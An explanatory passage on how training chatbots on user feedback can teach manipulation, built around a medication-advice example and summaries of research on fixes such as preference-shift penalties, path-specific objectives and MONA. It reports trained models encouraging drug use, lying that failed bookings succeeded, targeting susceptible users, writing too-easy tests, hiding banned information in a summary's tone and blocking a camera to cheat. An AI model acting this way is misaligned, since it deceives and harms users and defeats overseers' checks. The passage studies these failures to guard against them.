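Kasirzadeh and Evans also define when a trained system is exploiting its influence. They compare its policy with the one the same training would produce if recommendations couldn't change anyone's preferences. If the two policies would ever recommend different things, the real one exploits user tampering. The equivalent test for the tablet chatbot would retrain it on simulated users whose beliefs never change. The alarming answer would lose its advantage, but so would the careful answer's explanation of the risk, because it also works by changing what she believes, which makes advice harder to protect than recommendations.

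### Chatbots that targeted susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found similar behavior in language models. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The users treated the model as a therapist, asked it to book travel, asked whether to try something harmful such as smoking, or asked political questions.

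Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging drug use, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and agreeing with extreme political views. The setting closest to the tablet case involved trying something harmful, because the user acted on the advice and her experience affected her later ratings. The simulated users enjoyed the harmful action, and the chatbot learned to leave out its dangers, which made them more likely to go ahead. The researchers concede that this setup is unrealistic, since not everyone would enjoy the action.

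In a follow-up experiment, only 2% of the therapy users were susceptible, meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. Their profiles implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in these users and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

Such a pattern is easy to miss. If 2% of users are susceptible, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none of them. The model trained with that share of susceptible users also scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

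Williams and colleagues tried two fixes, with mixed results. They first added general safety data, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior in therapy conversations, but it improved the model's benchmark scores. They also used a second model to remove conversations it classified as harmful before each round of training. That often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of their trips.

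The experiment used small models that are now old, and no real users. It also provides little evidence about long horizons. Most of the training covered one or two turns, and training with up to ten was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm.

Later work has trained chatbots over whole conversations. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained one this way with simulated users. The chatbot's score on a separate evaluation, MindEval, rose at first, then fell while its reward kept rising. It had picked up habits that the reward model scored highly, such as stacking several questions together. When the researchers added penalties for such habits as they emerged, the MindEval score stayed high. These habits are far milder than encouraging drug use, and they exploit a reward model rather than a person. Still, the result shows that judging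 a longer stretch of conversation doesn't by itself stop a chatbot from gaming its reward.

### Whose preferences should count

Pressure can also change what the user wants, and then it is no longer obvious whose wishes the chatbot should serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, represent this with a *Dynamic Reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function. A DR-MDP has a family of them, *R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s′*), where θ is the person's cognitive state, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition probability covers both the outside world and the person:

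*P*(*s′*, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*)

The AI's action *a* can therefore change the standard she later judges it by. If no policy is best under every θ she could reach, the problem is *normatively ambiguous*, and the developer has to choose which θ to judge policies by.

In the tablet case, suppose the chatbot sends the user a message every month for a year. She begins calm. An alarming message frightens her starting the next month, and the fear lasts as long as the alarming messages continue. The values below are invented.

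| Value of one month's message | Honest | Alarming | No message |
|---|---|---|---|
| To her when calm | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| To her when frightened | 0 | 4 | 0 |

She resents being scared when she is calm, but when she is frightened she is grateful for every warning and sees no value in measured information. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and the table applies them to a developer who must send the same kind of message all year.

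| Objective | Who judges each message | Choice | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user as she is that month | Alarming (41 to 24) | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The user as she is at the end | Alarming (48 to 24) | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The user as she is at the start | Honest (24 to −36) | Keeps a user who arrives frightened in that state |
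| Natural shifts | The user as she would have become without the AI | Honest | Gives no credit for improving on that path |
| Constrained real-time | The user as she is, if the AI leaves her development unchanged | Honest | Rules out teaching |
| Myopic | The user now, counting only the next message | Honest | Overlooks later costs |
| Privileged | Whichever version the developer considers right | Depends on the developer | Imposes the developer's values |
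| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | Honest | May permit nothing but silence |

The last objective represents Pareto efficiency and "unambiguous desirability". A policy qualifies only if every reachable version of the user considers it at least as good as having no AI. Honest messages qualify because they score 24 and 0. Alarming messages don't, because the calm user gives them a score of −36.

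Several current methods resemble the riskier objectives. Recommenders trained for long-term engagement are close to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues compare RLHF to final reward, since people judge an answer after reading it. Asking the tablet user months later to endorse the advice has the same weakness as final reward.

An AI can also harm a user by sticking to her initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An AI that serves his initial ambition pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one even after he comes to dislike it.

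Which messages earn more reward also depends on the horizon. Over three months, honest messages earn more real-time reward, by 6 to 5, but over four months alarming ones do, by 9 to 8, because the chatbot has had time to make up the reward it lost by frightening her. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for simple cases where the change is irreversible. If the user's average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, a long enough horizon always makes the change worthwhile. But shortening the horizon can also hide delayed harm, as it does with clickbait.

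A developer can't tell from the rewards alone which influence is acceptable. Suppose the "alarming" messages are really lessons in measuring her own blood pressure, and "frightened" means "skilled". She finds the lessons tedious at first (−3), comes to value them (4) and then has no use for general information (0). Every figure is the same, but maximizing real-time reward now leads to the choice most people would want, and ParetoUD rules out useful lessons. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples. To distinguish teaching from manipulation, the developer needs information that isn't in the reward table, such as whether the messages are true.

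### Requiring honest replies

The most direct limit is to forbid the chatbot from misstating a risk, whatever the reward. The developer can check stated risks against clinical data, and the alarming answer fails that check.

But training will then favor the most effective reply that passes. "Stopping raises your risk of a stroke or heart attack by half" is true, but it sounds much worse than "from 10 in 1,000 to 15 in 1,000 a year", which describes the same increase. If the first wording keeps 80% of users on treatment and the second keeps 74%, a reward for staying on treatment favors the first. The booking chatbot similarly changed tactics when the filter removed its lies.

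The developer can deal with this case by requiring absolute figures and a mention of other drugs. But rules about facts don't cover pressure that makes no factual claim, such as saying "Think of your children" or asking the same question every morning until she gives in.

### Penalizing changes in the user

Another approach keeps the chatbot's reward but penalizes it for changing the user. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) developed this for recommenders in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They train a user model on past choices to predict how people's preferences would change under a new recommender. They then compare the prediction with "safe shifts", changes that they trust not to be especially harmful. A safe shift could be no change at all, or the change that would occur with random recommendations, a rough substitute for having no recommender.

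The training objective adds up three scores for the items that users choose:

engagement now + ν₁ · (engagement under initial preferences) + ν₂ · (engagement under natural preferences)

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the safe shifts count, and the experiments weighted all three scores equally. A recommender that has changed people's tastes can do well on the first score but does badly on the other two.

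| Recommender | Engagement | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and kept preferences much closer to both baselines. It also worked when the researchers trained the recommender on their learned user model instead of the true simulated users. However, that model underestimated the harm done by the unpenalized recommender, giving it a score of 1.28 by initial preferences when the true score was −0.08. All the users were simulated, and the researchers had designed them so that changing their preferences would increase engagement.

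For the tablet chatbot, the penalty could apply to changes in the user's estimate of her yearly risk without treatment. Suppose her estimate starts at 0.1%. The careful answer raises it to 1.5%, which is correct, and the alarming answer raises it to 30%. If the penalty subtracts one point from the treatment score for each percentage point of change, the careful answer scores 74 − 1.4 = 72.6 and the alarming one 85 − 29.9 = 55.1, so the penalty makes the careful answer score higher.

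Penalizing any change from a user's starting view works badly when she has already read something frightening and puts her risk at 20%. Correcting her incurs a penalty of 18.5 points, while agreeing with her incurs none. For a factual belief, the developer can solve this by measuring how far her belief ends up from the truth instead of from where she started. But there is no such reference point for how much she minds swollen ankles, or for how much risk she would accept to get rid of them.

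### Ignoring gains made through her beliefs

Even with a penalty for influencing the user, a chatbot can still gain by doing so if the reward is larger than the penalty. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose giving the agent no credit for such influence. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, as people's political beliefs are. The agent gets credit only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part.

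In one example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and an ordinary agent pushes the person into a river to get past. An agent whose objective treats the person's position as delicate calculates its reward as if the person will stay on the path, so it takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, this agent takes the short way.

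For advice, let *y*(*a*, *z*) be the outcome of reply *a* for a user with beliefs *z*, let *z*(*a*) be the beliefs the reply produces, and let *ā* be a default reply the developer trusts.

- ordinary value = E[*y*(*a*, *z*(*a*))]
- path-specific value = E[*y*(*a*, *z*(*ā*))]

Suppose the default is an honest leaflet about the risk, which would keep 66% of users on treatment. The careful answer gives the same information and also helps users contact their prescribers, which adds 8 percentage points. The alarming answer offers no such help and raises the figure to 85% only by frightening them. With beliefs fixed at what the leaflet would produce, the careful answer scores 74 and the alarming one scores 66, the same as the leaflet, so the objective no longer rewards frightening users.

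Explaining the risk no longer raises the score either. A reply that only helps her contact the prescriber would also score 74, because the calculation assumes she has read the leaflet. The developer would have to get her that information some other way, perhaps by attaching the leaflet to every reply. This objective suits practical help, such as reminders and drafted messages, better than explanation.

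Removing the incentive also doesn't guarantee that the user stays unchanged. The method assumes that the delicate part is *stable*, meaning unintended side effects on it are unlikely to do harm. In a test with simulated users who grew more interested in whatever they saw, the path-specific objective slowed the drift in their preferences with little loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift. For effects that occur over several steps, the developer can't identify the path-specific value from experiments alone and needs further assumptions or a simulation.

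### Judging each reply without its outcome

A chatbot can pressure a user over several conversations. In the first week, it might cast doubt on the prescriber's judgment. By the second month, the user might rely on the chatbot alone, and its reminders work better. If training rewards the chatbot when the user is in treatment at three months, that reward reinforces both the reminders and the earlier message that cast doubt on the prescriber.

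Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that breaks this link. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, MONA doesn't credit an action with the rewards that come later, only with

*r*^I(*s*, *a*) + *r*^A(*s*, *a*)

where *r*^I is the immediate reward and *r*^A is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer looks ahead but doesn't see what the action led to. In the tablet case, a clinician could score each message before anyone knows whether the user stayed on treatment. Even if the clinician missed the point of the remark about the prescriber, the later gains wouldn't reinforce it.

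Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three artificial settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy. In the second, the model summarized loan applications, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. Ordinary training taught it to hide the nationality in the summary's tone. MONA prevented both strategies, and the resulting programs did better on independent tests. The third setting was a grid game in which the agent could block a camera and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirms from the published data that the final cheating rate was 91.5% with ordinary training and zero with MONA.

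MONA wouldn't stop the alarming answer, because a single reply is enough to frighten the patient. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't prevent cheating in one step, and they give sycophancy as an example. Whether the system learns to give the alarming answer then depends on whether the clinician approves of scaring patients into taking their tablets.

The source of the approval also matters. When the researchers based approval on simulated outcomes, by letting a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision, the hidden signals came back. The summary's tone could steer the frozen copy too, just as an alarming tone could steer a simulated patient. Farquhar and colleagues therefore consider hindsight feedback riskier for future, much more capable systems. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they would rather improve monitoring.

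This leaves the developer with a conflict. A clinician reading two careful replies usually can't tell which will keep more people on treatment, which is why outcomes were attractive as an objective. One compromise is to run trials and give the results to the clinicians who approve replies. They could adopt the offer to draft a message to the prescriber because it works, and reject the "by half" wording even though it also works. The chatbot would learn more slowly, and it would never learn a useful approach that its overseers didn't understand.

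Replacing the clinician with a learned model would make approval cheaper, but this approach is largely untested. In Heath's small experiment, the agent trained with the best learned overseer did not cheat, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval. Training was very short, so the agent may not have had time to learn the task.

### Influence the user asks for

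All these limits do harm if they make developers ignore long-run effects. The permissive answer also changes what the user believes, and training a chatbot on ratings does not discourage it. Carroll and colleagues argue that leaving influence out of the model does more harm than good, because most systems that interact with people will affect their preferences anyway. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) likewise argues that systems that structure interaction are never neutral. It notes that public health programs deliberately try to change preferences about smoking and drug use, and that many people accept this as a response to addiction and misinformation.

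Some users want to be influenced. A student expects a tutor to change what she knows and perhaps what she enjoys. The tablet user might say, "I always give up after a month, so please keep at me." Reminders that would be nagging for someone else would then help her. But in the second month she may tell the chatbot to stop, so the design can't rely only on her first request. A sensible design would let her cancel at any time, perhaps after asking once whether she remembers why she wanted the reminders.

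In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that pushes a position and tries to influence users. Many wanted to make their own decisions, and others worried about bias. The other 82% would not necessarily welcome such AI.

A good outcome isn't enough to make influence legitimate. When Sharma and colleagues classified conversations, they defined an AI as distorting a user's actions if those actions don't express her authentic values, particularly when its guidance "bypasses the user's own judgment". The alarming answer can distort a user's actions even if it improves her health. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes that systems with more power over people's preferences should meet stronger requirements for disclosure, reversibility, ways to contest their influence, endorsement on reflection and independent measures of well-being.

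The developer can test two of these requirements, disclosure and endorsement, in a trial that compares the two true wordings of the risk. After three months, the developer could show all users both wordings, explain that the chatbot had used one because it kept more people on treatment, and ask which they would have preferred. A month later, the developer could check who is still taking a suitable drug. If the share in the "by half" group falls from 80% to about the other group's level, the lead depended on users not seeing the plainer figures. If the lead remains and most users prefer the "by half" wording, the developer has a much better case for keeping it.
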